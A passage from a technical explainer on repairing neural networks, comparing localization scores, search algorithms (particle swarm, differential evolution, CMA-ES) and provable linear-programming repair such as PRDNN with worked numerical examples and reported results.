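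Although Dong and colleagues sometimes describe step 5 as tuning weights, their algorithm sets the neuron's output directly because this is faster. This affects which neurons it can select. In the three-weight example, if the loss is −s, its gradients with respect to the three activations are −1, 3 and −4, so the method selects the third neuron, which the weight-based scores missed because it is off on the failing input. With the step size of 0.35 Dong and colleagues used for ACAS Xu, the neuron's output rises from 0 to 1.4. The failing input's score becomes 4.6 and the passing input's becomes −3.4, so both are correct.

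The result is a collection of networks, one for each repaired part of the region, and a gate that sends each input to the right network. IDNN also freezes neurons, but here the frozen values apply only where the original network failed verification, and all other inputs still go to the original network.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on 36 cases in which an ACAS Xu network violates a property. Each case had between 2 and 22 parts to repair. On average, the method repaired 98.46% of the parts by changing about three of the network's 300 neurons. It repaired every part in 32 cases and left six parts unrepaired across the other four. Dong and colleagues suggest raising an alarm whenever an input falls into an unrepaired part. On sampled inputs that had already met the property, the repaired and original networks gave the same advice 97.51% of the time.

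Of the 36 cases, 34 concern the second property, whose violations Katz and colleagues had judged acceptable. These cases make a useful benchmark, but repairing them doesn't necessarily make the system safer.

The experiments also give little evidence about whether the gradient selected the right neurons, because Dong and colleagues did not try random ones. Holding any influential neuron constant may be enough when a repair has to work only in a small part of the region. Doing so also makes the network easier to verify, since the verifier no longer has to approximate that neuron's ReLU.

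Repairing an image classifier for one image can reduce its accuracy on others. Dong and colleagues repaired networks so that small changes to a chosen image could not alter its label, then removed the gate and measured the repaired networks' accuracy on ordinary test images. An MNIST network with three hidden layers kept 98.7% of its original accuracy, but one with seven kept only 65.5%. The selected neurons are therefore places where a local correction works, but they may also help the network classify other inputs correctly.

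Verification took 99.98% of the repair time on ACAS Xu, where a repair took about six minutes on average. The loop might also never end without its limits, since each correction can create a new violation. In *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023), Boetius, Leue and Sutter prove that counterexample-guided repair terminates for some simpler models but not always in a general setting. They leave the question open for neural networks.

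The same approach can work for other properties, such as fairness. FaVeR, a method by Fayyazi, Xiao and colleagues, uses counterexamples from a fairness verifier to search for highly sensitive neurons, then adjusts their weights.

### Scoring a neuron over the whole region

Dong and colleagues' method uses the verifier to determine which parts of the region need repair, but it still ranks neurons using one counterexample at a time. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2024) use linear relaxation for the ranking itself in *VeRe*. They argue that methods based on gradients or causal effects depend heavily on the quality of the available failing data.

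VeRe calculates a neuron's repair significance, which is how much adjusting the neuron's value within an interval could reduce the violation. It then optimizes the parameters of the neurons with the highest significance.

In a simplified calculation for the fairness network, linear relaxation gives y a lower bound of −0.96, so the estimated violation is 0.96. If the first neuron can be set to any value between 0 and 14, the best choice is 0, since the neuron only lowers y. The second neuron can still reach 14, so the lower bound on y becomes 1 − 1.4 = −0.4. The estimated violation falls from 0.96 to 0.4, and the difference, 0.56, is the first neuron's significance.

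The second neuron gets the same score, because the network treats x2 and −x2 alike. A score over the whole region identifies both neurons, while the single counterexample favored one. Adjusting only the first neuron's value within this interval can't complete the repair, because at x1 = 8 and x2 = −1, y is −0.4 even when that neuron outputs 0.

However, the relaxation's errors also affect the score. Silencing the first neuron raises the true minimum of y by only 0.2, from −0.6 to −0.4. The other 0.36 of its significance comes from the bounds becoming exact once the verifier no longer has to approximate that neuron. In this simplified form, the score can favor a neuron because its range is hard to bound, even if another neuron contributes more to the actual violation. Smaller regions would reduce this bias.

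Ma, Yang and colleagues report that VeRe repaired all 36 of their safety tasks, with an average generalization of 99.87%. Because this average is below 100%, at least one repaired network must still violate its property somewhere in the region. Ma, Wang and colleagues accordingly list VeRe in their later comparison as a method without guarantees, for single inputs as well as for regions. They say it localizes faults more precisely when failing data are scarce, but still needs extra clean data for the repair.

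### Provable repair without selecting neurons

Two later methods by some of the same researchers guarantee the result without scoring neurons. The first, ProRepair, divides the network into early layers, which extract features from the input, and later layers, which classify those features. It can change any weight in the early layers but keeps the later layers unchanged.

Earlier provable methods instead changed only the last few layers, because changing an early layer can switch later neurons on or off, which their solvers can't handle. Ma, Wang and colleagues argue that this restriction forces large changes to the layers that separate the classes. In one backdoor repair, APRNN, one of these earlier methods, lost nearly 40% of accuracy, while ProRepair lost 1.5%.

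ProRepair relies on the preimage, the set of feature values for which the later layers give a correct answer. The exact preimage is too complex to compute, so ProRepair searches for a small box inside it. It starts with a box around the failing input's current features and shifts it until linear relaxation proves that every point inside gives a correct answer. Gradient descent then adjusts the early layers to move the features toward the center of the box. Once the features are inside the box, the repaired network is certain to classify the input correctly.

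When the property covers a region, ProRepair uses linear relaxation to look for the worst violation, repairs it, and runs the verifier again. It then splits each part that fails verification, and chooses the input to split by its refine score:

refine score = width of the input's range × estimated effect of the input on the violation

In the fairness network, linear relaxation gives y ≥ 0.16 − 0.14·x1. The first input therefore scores 8 · 0.14 = 1.12, and the second scores 0 because its effects cancel. Splitting the first input's range in half raises the lower bound on y in the worse half from −0.96 to −0.75. Splitting the second input's range would raise it only to −0.86.

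ProRepair thus localizes the problem among the inputs instead of the neurons. On 36 ACAS Xu networks that violate the second property, splitting the input with the widest range repaired 34 networks and took 358 steps on average. Using the refine score instead repaired all 36 in an average of 150 steps. APRNN repaired eight of the networks.

ProF, the fairness method of Ma, Xuan and colleagues, can change every weight, but does so in two stages. In the first, gradient descent adjusts all the layers except the last to narrow the bounds on the last hidden layer's activations among similar people, using a small set of training data to preserve accuracy. This stage runs for a fixed number of steps and guarantees nothing. In the second, ProF holds those layers constant and uses a solver to find the smallest change to the last layer's weights and bias for which the bounds prove that all similar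 people get the same prediction.

Tighter bounds allow a smaller change. The table shows what happens in the example network if the solver changes both output weights by the same amount from their original value of −0.1.

| How the hidden neurons are bounded | Lower bound on y before repair | Output weights after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Each separately, by intervals | −1.8 | −0.036 |
| Together, by linear relaxation | −0.96 | −0.051 |
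| Exactly | −0.6 | −0.0625 |

A repair based on interval bounds would reduce both neurons' influence by almost two thirds, although three eighths would be enough. ProF uses linear relaxation in its second stage to avoid some of this excess reduction.

### Where the guarantee comes from

Ma, Wang and colleagues divide repair methods into heuristic ones based on fault localization and provable ones. In their view, localization finds neurons that correlate with failures, needs a lot of data, and does not guarantee that the repaired network satisfies the property. One of their comparisons supports this concern. Given 50 failing images in each of 24 backdoor tasks, I-REPAIR, which combines fault localization with fine-tuning, corrected an average of only about 35% of the images, even though it also had clean training data, while ProRepair corrected all of them.

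A method that chooses neurons by a heuristic can still provide a guarantee. Dong and colleagues select neurons by gradient, and their method provides a proof for every part it repairs, because it accepts a change only after the change passes verification. VeRe uses a verifier's techniques to choose neurons but provides no such proof. Its significance scores describe the original network, and the bounds behind them no longer apply once the optimization has changed the weights. Even when a verifier computes the localization scores, a guarantee requires verifying the repaired network.

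Anyone can add such a check to a heuristic repair. Ma, Xuan and colleagues checked CARE's repairs on nine fairness tasks, each with a repair set of 100 people. For each person, they tested every similar person if there were finitely many, and used an exact solver otherwise. CARE reduced the average share of people with at least one unfair prediction from 9.22% to 3.33%, and ProF reduced it to zero. In three tasks, CARE's repair also passed for all 100 people, so those repairs have the same guarantee as ProF's.

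The guarantee covers only the regions the verifier checked. On the full data sets, which include people outside the repair set, ProF reduced the average share of people affected by unfair predictions from 10.56% to 0.43%, compared with 4.54% for CARE.

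## How does a search find new values for the chosen weights?

Training finds new weight values by following a gradient, but a repair has to increase the number of inputs the network gets right, and that number has no useful gradient. It is flat almost everywhere and jumps at a few points. In the three-weight example, raising w1 from 1 to 1.4 moves the failing input's score from −1 to −0.2, but the input becomes correct only when w1 passes 1.5. A backdoor's success rate and a violation rate are flat with jumps in the same way.

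Fine-tuning lowers a loss, which changes smoothly as the weights change. A search instead tries many candidates, each a list of new values for the selected weights. It runs the network with each candidate, scores the results with a formula called the fitness function, and uses the scores to propose better candidates. Because a search only has to run the network, it works with any activation function and any requirement that can be measured.

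### Grading a candidate

In the first version of Arachne, Sohn and colleagues combine counts of correct answers with losses:

fitness = (N_patched + 1) / (Loss on failing inputs + 1) + (N_intact + 1) / (Loss on passing inputs + 1)

N_patched is the number of failing inputs that the candidate corrects, and N_intact is the number of passing inputs that stay correct. The losses measure progress when neither count changes. For the three-weight example, let the loss be how far a score is on the wrong side of zero. With the original weights, the failing input has a loss of 1 and the passing input a loss of 0, so the fitness is 1/2 + 2/1 = 2.5, compared with 4 for a full repair.

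When passing inputs far outnumber failing ones, this formula can increase more when correct answers become slightly more confident than when a failing input is corrected. Suppose there are 200 passing inputs with an average loss of 0.05 and one failing input with a loss of 1.5. Correcting the failing input and lowering its loss to 0.6 raises the first term from 0.4 to 1.25. Lowering the average loss on the passing inputs to 0.04, without changing any answers, raises the second term from 191.4 to 193.3, which is more than twice the increase from the repair.

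The later version of Arachne removes this incentive. Sohn and colleagues give every correct answer a score of exactly 1 and every wrong answer a score of 1 / (loss + 1), then add up the scores:

fitness = sum of scores on passing inputs + α · sum of scores on failing inputs

The standard value of α is 10, so correcting one failing input can make up for breaking as many as ten passing ones.

CARE's fitness function contains no losses. Sun and colleagues use

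fitness = (1 − α) · misbehavior + α · (1 − accuracy)

and look for the lowest value instead of the highest. Misbehavior is a rate measured on many inputs, such as the share of triggered images that the backdoor sends to the attacker's class. The two α's work in opposite directions: a larger α puts more weight on the failures in Arachne and more weight on accuracy in CARE.

### Particle swarm optimization

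CARE and the first version of Arachne search by particle swarm optimization, which imitates the way a flock of birds or a school of fish moves. Each candidate is a particle with a position x (its current weight values) and a velocity v (its latest step). The algorithm records the best position each particle has visited, p, and the best position any particle has visited, g. In every round, each particle moves as follows:

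v ← ω · v + r1 · (p − x) + r2 · (g − x)

x ← x + v

The first term continues the particle's previous step, the second pulls the particle toward its own best position, and the third pulls it toward the swarm's best. The algorithm draws r1 and r2 at random each time, so particles explore different routes. In CARE, ω is 0.8 and the random numbers lie between 0 and 0.41.

Suppose the search may change w1 and w2 in the three-weight example, the two weights that the first version of Arachne selects. One particle has just moved from (1.3, −3.0) to (1.5, −3.5), so its velocity is (0.2, −0.5). Its previous position was slightly better and remains its personal best. The swarm's best is (2.5, −3.8), which corrects the failing input but breaks the passing one. If r1 is 0.2 and r2 is 0.4, the new velocity is

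0.8 · (0.2, −0.5) + 0.2 · (−0.2, 0.5) + 0.4 · (1.0, −0.3) = (0.52, −0.42)

and the particle moves to (2.02, −3.92). The table grades each position with Arachne's first fitness function.

| Position | w1 | w2 | Score s, failing input | Score s, passing input | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 1 | −3 | −1 | −1 | 2.50 |
| Particle before the move | 1.5 | −3.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 2.67 |
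| Particle's best | 1.3 | −3.0 | −0.4 | −0.1 | 2.71 |
| Swarm's best | 2.5 | −3.8 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 2.77 |
| Particle after the move | 2.02 | −3.92 | 0.12 | −1.62 | 4.00 |

The new position is a repair, although neither of the positions that attracted the particle was one. Real searches usually need many rounds.

Arachne's particles take much larger steps. Arachne multiplies the whole right-hand side by about 0.73, sets ω to 1, and lets each of the two random numbers go up to 4.1. In the usual recipe, the two upper limits add up to 4.1. Sohn and colleagues also keep the velocity between one fifth and five times the range of the layer's weights. A particle that must always move by at least a fifth of that range can't make fine adjustments, so these settings are better for finding some repair than a small one.

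The two methods also start from different values. Arachne draws each starting value from a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as all the weights between the last two layers. This value is typical of the layer but may be far from the weight's original value. An unusually large weight, for example, will probably start much smaller, so it changes substantially before the search begins. CARE starts every particle at the original weights with zero velocity, as does BIRDNN, the method of Liang and colleagues. Implemented exactly as described, this search would never move, because every difference between positions in the update would be zero, so a working program has to scatter the particles a little.

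Arachne uses 100 particles, and CARE uses 20. Both run for at most 100 rounds and stop early if ten rounds in a row bring no improvement. CARE also stops as soon as the network meets the requirement. When CARE repaired gender bias in the census network, the search ended in round 17, so it had found its best candidate by about round 7.

### How much the balance matters

Sun and colleagues repeated CARE's repairs with values of α from 0.1 to 0.9. Changing α affected fairness most. For the network that predicts responses to a bank's marketing, unfairness fell from 5.4 percentage points to 0.1 with α at 0.1, but only to 3.7 with α at 0.9. With α above 0.7, the repaired network was more accurate than the original, because the search was mostly optimizing accuracy. On the census network, an α of 0.2 reduced accuracy from 88% to 83%.

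Repairs of backdoors and safety violations were less sensitive to α. Removing a backdoor reduced accuracy by less than 1% at every α, and in two of the three networks the removal worked about equally well at every value. Sun and colleagues explain that removing a backdoor can improve accuracy, so the two goals hardly conflict. Fairness and accuracy often do conflict, and the choice of α then depends on what the network is for. Sun and colleagues chose values from 0.1 to 0.8. CARE returns an error if accuracy falls by more than 3%, and the user then has to choose a larger α.

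Ishimoto and colleagues, however, found that values of α from 1 to 10 made no significant difference to repair or break rates in RepTran, which uses the later Arachne's scores. This is probably because they changed the formula to average the scores within each group of inputs instead of adding them up. One of their repair sets has 19 failing images and roughly 9,000 passing ones, so even with α at 1, correcting one failing image counts for as much as breaking more than 450 passing ones. With α at 10, it counts for as much as breaking more than 4,500. Every value they tried therefore made the search prioritize correcting failures, and much smaller values might have lowered the break rate.

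The right balance also depends on the task. Sohn and colleagues lowered Arachne's α from 10 to 2 for a gender classifier and to 1 for a tweet sentiment classifier. They suspect that a large α makes overfitting more likely when a task has only two or three classes.

### Differential evolution

The later version of Arachne and RepTran use differential evolution, which builds new candidates out of the differences between existing ones. For each candidate X, the algorithm picks three others at random and computes

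V = X1 + F · (X2 − X3)

It then mixes V with X, a step called crossover. Each weight takes its value from V with probability CR and otherwise keeps its value from X, and at least one value always comes from V. The result replaces X if its fitness is at least as high as X's, so no candidate gets worse.

If X = (1, −3), X1 = (2.5, −3.8), X2 = (1.1, −3.4), X3 = (1.5, −3.0) and F = 0.5, then X2 − X3 is (−0.4, −0.4) and V is (2.3, −4.0), which repairs the example. But if crossover keeps w2 from X, the result is (2.3, −3.0), which breaks the passing input. A low CR changes few weights at a time, so it suits weights that can be improved separately. Arachne uses a CR of 0.7 and draws F between 0.5 and 1 in each round. The search needs no preset step size, because the differences shrink as the candidates gather around a good solution.

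| | Arachne, first version | CARE | Arachne, later version | RepTran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Particle swarm | Particle swarm | Differential evolution | Differential evolution |
| Candidates per round | 100 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Maximum rounds | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Starting values | Typical for the layer | Original weights | Typical for the layer | Typical for the layer |

Sohn and colleagues chose 100 candidates because earlier research had found that number to be enough for fewer than 30 variables, and Arachne mostly selects fewer than 30 weights. RepTran also uses 100 candidates, but for 472 weights. Its high repair rates suggest that many different settings of those weights correct the targeted errors, so the search doesn't have to find a rare one.

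### Learning which weights should change together

In the example with two free weights, w1 has to rise above 1.6, and the range allowed for w2 depends on w1. If w1 is 2, w2 must lie between −4 and −3.5. If w1 is 3, w2 must lie between −6 and −4.25. Good candidates therefore combine a high w1 with a low w2.

CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), the search algorithm in SHARPEN, learns such relationships explicitly. It draws candidate changes δ from a bell-shaped distribution with a mean m, an overall step size σ and a covariance matrix C, which records how each pair of weights varies together:

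δ ~ N(m, σ² · C)

SHARPEN starts with the mean m = 0, which means no change to the original weights. In each round, CMA-ES ranks the candidates, moves the mean toward the better ones and reshapes C so that the next candidates spread out in the directions that produced better ones. In the example, the entry of C for w1 and w2 would become negative, and most new candidates would raise one weight while lowering the other.

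Sun, Chen and colleagues minimize an objective with four parts: the misbehavior, the loss of accuracy, the gap between the activations on failing inputs and the network's original activations on benign ones, and the size of the change, ‖δ‖². The fitness functions of Arachne and CARE lack the last part, so they don't penalize a large change that does no harm on the measured inputs. The coefficient of the size term is only 0.001, however, compared with 20 for lost accuracy.

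To see how much the algorithm matters, Sun, Chen and colleagues repaired the same neurons with RACOS, which repeatedly narrows the box of values it searches. Over five fairness tasks, RACOS reduced unfairness by 87.4% and accuracy by 3.0%, while CMA-ES reduced them by 78.1% and 1.8%. They conclude that CMA-ES balances the two better. But RACOS has the higher overall score, 84.4 to 76.2, when they compare repair methods by subtracting the loss of accuracy from the reduction in misbehavior. Both algorithms worked, which supports their broader claim that a successful repair does not depend on a particular optimizer, at least in small networks.

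Evidence for the other choices is weaker. Sun and colleagues preferred particle swarm optimization to genetic algorithms because they expected it to need fewer rounds, but they did not test the two against each other. Sohn and colleagues switched Arachne from particle swarm optimization to differential evolution, but they changed its localization and fitness function in the same revision, so the results from the two versions don't show which search is better.

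### Mutation as a repair and as a test

A genetic algorithm keeps the best candidates of each round, recombines their values and makes random changes called mutations. *Repairing DNN Architecture* (2023) describes GenMuNN, which applies this method to neural networks. GenMuNN ranks the weights by their effect on the predictions and uses the ranking to generate mutants (copies of the network with some weights altered), so that the random changes are directed to weights that can affect the answer. It then evaluates and evolves the mutants over several generations. Differential evolution also has a mutation step, but it uses other candidates to set the size and direction of each change.

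Mutation can also locate faults, because altering part of a network and observing the failures tests that part's causal effect. *On Accelerating Deep Neural Network Mutation Analysis by Neuron and Mutant Clustering* (2025) presents DeepMaacc, a tool that makes three mutants for each neuron. The first changes the neuron's weights and bias by a set fraction, normally 0.1, the second sets them to zero, and the third reverses their signs. DeepMaacc can also apply each change to a cluster of neurons at once, which reduces the number of mutants to run.

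The tool deepmufl, from *Mutation-based Fault Localization of Deep Neural Networks* (2023), uses such experiments to rank layers. It runs every mutant on the test inputs and notes which results differ from the original network's. It then scores each mutant using SBI, a formula from software debugging that gives the share of the changed results that belong to failing inputs. Each layer gets the highest score among its mutants, and the tool shows the ranked layers to a developer. In the paper's example, four inputs fail and two pass. One mutant changes only the two passing results, so it scores 0.

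In the three-weight example, the result depends heavily on the type of mutation. Halving w1 changes neither answer, while doubling it corrects the failing input but breaks the passing one, which gives a score of 1/2. Halving w2 changes both answers, and doubling it changes neither. No change to w3 can correct the failing input, because the third neuron is off for that input. A mutation test can therefore overlook a useful weight if it changes the weight in the wrong direction or by too little. Like the gradient scores, it also misses w3's usefulness in protecting the passing input.

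### Why these searches need a short list of weights

Running a candidate gives the search one score, however many weights the candidate contains, whereas computing a gradient gives a slope for every weight and takes about as much compute as a few runs. So a search gets much less information per run than gradient descent, and the gap widens with every added weight. This is why CARE's search over all the weights had not converged when it reached its time limit.

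CMA-ES also reaches a limit of memory. The covariance matrix for n weights has n(n + 1)/2 distinct entries.

| Number of weights | Distinct entries in the covariance matrix |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3 |
| 100 | 5,050 |
| 472 (RepTran's selection) | 111,628 |
| 1,000,000 | about 500 billion |
| 4,700,000 (the layers RepTran searches in) | about 11 trillion |

At 4 bytes per entry, the matrix for a million weights would take 2 terabytes. Sun, Chen and colleagues therefore say that localization makes CMA-ES feasible. Particle swarms and differential evolution store only a few numbers per weight and candidate, so memory limits them much less, but they still have to find good values for every weight.

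Once the list of weights is short, its exact length has only a limited effect on search time, because most of the time goes into running the network on the repair set, and a run takes equally long whether 10 or 400 weights have new values. SHARPEN's repair time hardly changed with the number of neurons selected, though repair quality peaked at 20 neurons and then declined. RepTran took 476 seconds on average to repair with 472 weights, while Arachne took 621 seconds with 11. RepTran found good candidates quickly and stopped early in 88% of its runs. A search over 11 random weights stopped early in 91% of runs, but only because nothing it tried had any effect. When the weights were random, though, a search over 472 took longer than a search over 11 (609 seconds compared with 431).

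BIRDNN copies CARE's particle swarm settings but finishes its search much sooner, which Liang and colleagues similarly attribute to a better choice of neurons. But BIRDNN changed only ten neurons, whereas CARE usually changes 10%, which would be about 30, and the methods' fitness functions balance the two goals differently.

Fine-tuning can be faster than searching, even when the search changes only selected parts of a network. Ishimoto and colleagues compared RepTran with a variant of PRoViT, a repair method for Vision Transformers. The variant fine-tunes all 4.7 million weights of the same two layers until the network classifies every failing image in the repair set correctly. It took 84% less time than RepTran on average. When a smooth loss is available, a search is therefore worth using only if it breaks fewer predictions that were already correct.

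### Overfitting the repair set

A search can correct the failing inputs used in the repair without correcting similar ones. RepTran's repair sets contain at most a few dozen failing images, and many different settings of its 472 weights will correct so small a set. Some of these settings will correct the general confusion between two classes, while others will rely on peculiarities of those images.

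Passing inputs help rule out weight values that would break answers the network already gets right. The later version of Arachne therefore evaluates each candidate set of values on every available passing input, although it uses only a small sample of them to choose which weights to change. But passing inputs do little to show whether a correction will carry over to new failures of the same kind. Showing this takes a larger and more varied set of failing inputs, or a separate set of failures for testing the repair.

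A small sample of passing inputs is weak protection for the network's other answers. Sohn and colleagues repaired a fully trained CIFAR-10 classifier 20 times in a row with the first version of Arachne, giving it one new failing image and 200 passing ones each time. It succeeded 15 times, and none of those repairs broke any of its 200 passing images. But by the end, accuracy had fallen from 100% to 98.9% on the training images and from 72.3% to 70.0% on images the classifier had never seen. One of the repairs lowered accuracy on the unseen images by 0.64 points. A repair that breaks 0.5% of all passing inputs has a 37% chance of breaking none of 200 picked at random, and the chance is higher when the search optimizes its result on those 200. The passing images also came from the training data, which a fully trained network classifies with more confidence than new images, so they were among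 the hardest to break.

A repair that fits the repair set perfectly can still fix other failures. Ishimoto and colleagues say that the fine-tuned version of PRoViT gained its speed by overfitting, since it stops only when the model classifies every failing image in the repair set correctly. On separate test images, its break rate was indeed 20% higher than RepTran's on average, so it did more harm to passing inputs, which this kind of fine-tuning does not check before it stops. But its repair rate was also 10% higher, so what it learned from a few dozen failures carried over to new ones.

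## Which layer should be repaired, and how large is the resulting problem?

A search-based repair method needs a short list of weights, but a solver can work with a whole layer at once if the requirements are linear in that layer's weights. The engineer then doesn't need to score individual weights, but still has to choose the repair layer, the one layer whose weights may change.

### Why the last layer is the usual default

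Most networks apply no activation function in the last layer, and changing that layer's weights does not change its inputs. Requirements on the network's outputs for a list of inputs are therefore linear inequalities in those weights. Finding the smallest weight change that satisfies them is a linear program, which solvers can handle in polynomial time (time that grows as a power of the problem's size).

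In the three-weight example, suppose that s must be at least 0.1 on the failing input and at most −0.1 on the passing one. If Δ1, Δ2 and Δ3 are the changes to the three weights, the linear program has two inequalities:

2·Δ1 + Δ2 ≥ 1.1

3·Δ1 + 4·Δ2 + 2·Δ3 ≤ 0.9

The smallest total change is Δ1 = 0.55 and Δ3 = −0.375, which gives the weights (1.55, −3, 3.625). This solution lowers w3, which the scores based on the failing input had missed. The solver needs no ranking of the weights because it solves for all three changes at once, using both inputs.

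Earlier layers lack this advantage because changing their weights can switch neurons on or off. Sotoudeh and Thakur note that repairing even a single layer is NP-hard in general. They report that an earlier exact method, by Goldberger and colleagues, could repair an ACAS Xu network on only three inputs after running for a few days.

### How a decoupled network makes any layer linear

Sotoudeh and Thakur's method, PRDNN, avoids the difficulty by giving the network two copies of its weights. One copy, the activation channel, keeps the original weights and determines only which neurons are on. The other, the value channel, computes the output, but its neurons switch on and off with their counterparts in the activation channel. PRDNN changes one layer of the value channel, so a repair never changes which neurons are on for a given input. If the activation function is smooth, each neuron in the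 value channel uses the tangent to that function at the neuron's original weighted sum.

For positive inputs, one of their examples reduces to two hidden neurons:

h1 = ReLU(x)

h2 = ReLU(x − 1)

y = −h1 + h2

The output is −0.5 at x = 0.5 and −1 at x = 1.5. The specification requires it to lie between −1 and −0.8 at the first input and between −0.2 and 0 at the second. Let the repair change the weight into h1 by Δ1, the weight into h2 by Δ2 and the bias of h2 by Δ3. If no neuron switches, the new outputs are

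y(0.5) = −0.5 − 0.5·Δ1

y(1.5) = −1 − 1.5·Δ1 + 1.5·Δ2 + Δ3

The smallest total change that meets the specification is Δ1 = 0.6 and Δ2 ≈ 1.13, which moves the outputs to −0.8 and −0.2. In an ordinary network this repair would fail because the larger weight would switch h2 on at x = 0.47 instead of x = 1. h2 would then add 0.07 to the output at x = 0.5 and raise it to −0.73. In the decoupled network, h2 still switches on at x = 1, so the repair meets the specification.

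The same reasoning applies to any layer of any size. Write N(x) for the original output on input x, Δ for the list of changes to the layer's weights, and J for the Jacobian, a table of the rates at which each output changes with each of those weights. The repaired output is exactly N(x) + JΔ, however large the changes are. If the specification for x has the form A·N(x) ≤ b, where A and b hold the coefficients of its inequalities, the repair has to satisfy

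A(N(x) + JΔ) ≤ b

Δ is the only unknown here, so this is a list of linear inequalities. The solver either finds the smallest Δ that satisfies them or proves that none exists.

Decoupling has some drawbacks. In the example, the repaired output jumps at x = 1 from −1.6 to −0.47, because h2 now switches on at a value of 1.13 instead of 0. A change to the last layer can't cause such jumps, since its weights only multiply activations that change continuously across the boundary. The repaired network also needs extra computation. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) reports 0.35 seconds for 10,000 digit images, compared with 0.2 seconds for the original network.

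A proof that repairing a layer is infeasible also applies only to the decoupled network. Tao and colleagues give an example with three inputs, 2.5, 3 and 3.5, that lie on the same straight piece of a network. The output should be at most 0.4 at the first, at least 0.5 at the second and at most 0.5 at the third. On a straight line the middle output is the average of the other two, so it can't exceed 0.45, and PRDNN finds no repair. An ordinary network can meet all three requirements by moving a bend to a point between the inputs.

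### Counting the unknowns and the inequalities

The linear program has one unknown for each weight in the repair layer. The number of inequalities is the number of inputs times the inequalities each input needs. Requiring one class to score highest takes nine inequalities per image when there are ten classes, and 999 when there are 1,000.

PRDNN reduces a specification over a region to finitely many inputs. The repair doesn't move the boundaries between the network's linear pieces, and on each piece a linear requirement holds everywhere if it holds at the corners. PRDNN lists the corners of every piece inside the region and treats them as repair inputs. It lists a corner shared by two pieces once for each piece, because the output may jump there.

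The 100 lines from clean to foggy digits produce 16,024 such points, which give about 144,000 inequalities. The digit classifier has 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 neurons and ten outputs. The next table shows how the size of the linear program depends on the repair layer.

| Repair layer | Weights and biases | Coefficients in the linear program, at most | Time | Generalization | Drawdown |
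|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78,500 | 11.3 billion | not tried | not tried | not tried |
| 2 | 10,100 | 1.46 billion | 656 s | 42.9 points | 2.4 points |
| 3 (last) | 1,010 | 146 million | 18 s | 46.0 points | 5.9 points |

Sotoudeh and Thakur left out the first layer because it has too many weights. Layer 2 has ten times as many unknowns as layer 3, and the solver took 48 times as long on it (624 seconds versus 13). Convolutional networks avoid this problem because the number of weights in a filter doesn't depend on the size of the image.

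The number of linear pieces limits the method more severely. In theory, this number grows roughly as the nth power of the number of neurons for an n-dimensional region. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, which suggests on the order of 90,000 pieces in a plane and over 2 trillion in the full five-dimensional input space. PRDNN therefore repairs only lines and planes.

### What happened when researchers tried each layer

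Sotoudeh and Thakur ran PRDNN on each of SqueezeNet's ten adjustable layers, with repair sets of 100, 200, 400 and 752 photographs. They compared it with fine-tuning all the weights until the network classified every photograph in the set correctly. Drawdown is the accuracy lost on about 500 ordinary images, in percentage points. For fine-tuning, the table shows whichever of two settings had the lower drawdown.

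| Photographs | Layers with a repair | Drawdown, best layer | Drawdown, worst layer | Drawdown, fastest layer | Drawdown, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 of 10 | 3.6 | 39.0 | 39.0 | 8.2 |
| 200 | 10 of 10 | 1.1 | 40.8 | 31.4 | 9.6 |
| 400 | 10 of 10 | 5.1 | 51.4 | 45.0 | 11.1 |
| 752 | 7 of 10 | 5.3 | 58.8 | 58.8 | 13.4 |

Repairing the best layer did less than half as much damage as fine-tuning, but repairing the worst layer did about four times as much. Restricting a repair to one layer therefore does not by itself prevent damage. With 752 photographs, repairing the worst layer would reduce the network's accuracy from 93.6% to about 35%, even though the solver had found the smallest possible change in that layer.

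In the runs with 400 photographs, drawdown was much higher for repairs to early layers and consistently lower for repairs to later ones. This is probably because early layers detect simple features, such as edges, that the network needs for ordinary images as much as for difficult ones. Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest concentrating on later layers when repairing networks trained on ImageNet, the large photograph collection SqueezeNet was built for.

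They also fine-tuned single layers, penalizing the size of the change and stopping once accuracy fell on images held out from the repair set. This caused almost no drawdown in the best layer, but that may be because it repaired so little: the network still classified at most 28% of the repair photographs correctly.

The digit classifier is an exception to the advice to choose the latest layer. Repairing layer 2 caused less than half the drawdown of repairing layer 3 and generalized only slightly less, and the same was true with 25 and 50 lines. With ten lines, the gap in drawdown was wider still (1.3 points for layer 2 compared with 5.7 for layer 3). The last layer's main advantage here is speed.

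Fine-tuning also did better on this task than Sotoudeh and Thakur's summary suggests. With the lower of two learning rates and points sampled from the 100 lines, it took 1.6 seconds and gained 60.0 points on other foggy digits, more than PRDNN gained in either layer. Its drawdown of 3.2 points was between PRDNN's drawdowns for the two layers. With the higher learning rate, its drawdown was 31.4 points, and on 50 lines it never converged and ended with close to chance accuracy. PRDNN doesn't require choosing a learning rate, and it guarantees the right answer at every point on the lines.

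The third experiment used the ACAS Xu network that violates the eighth property. PRDNN can't handle the property's five-dimensional region, so Sotoudeh and Thakur used ten random planes through it that contained violations. The property also accepts either of two advisories. A linear program can't express that choice, so they required, at each corner, whichever of the two the original network had preferred. Only the last layer could be repaired, and PRDNN found the repair in 21 seconds.

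That layer has 255 weights and biases, about a tenth as many as most of the hidden layers, so having more unknowns doesn't guarantee that repairing a layer is feasible. The repaired network corrected 5,176 of 5,466 violations outside the repair set and broke none of 5,466 inputs that had been correct. Fine-tuning all the weights corrected slightly more violations, 5,250, but broke 650 of the correct inputs. Consistent with PRDNN's results, fine-tuning either of the last two layers alone corrected all the violations outside the repair set, while fine-tuning any other single layer corrected fewer than 10%.

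However, Liang and colleagues corrected nearly all the sampled failures of this network, whichever layer they repaired. The two results are compatible because PRDNN's task was stricter. It had to satisfy the specification at every point of ten planes, with a fixed choice of advisory and without switching any neuron. Whether a layer can be repaired thus depends on the specification and the repair method as well as on the network.

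In the three experiments, a late layer was best for SqueezeNet, the last layer was the only feasible one for ACAS Xu, and changing the second-to-last layer did the least damage in the digit classifier. A late layer is a reasonable first guess for an image classifier, but this isn't a general rule. ProRepair instead changes only the early layers.

### Spreading the change over several layers

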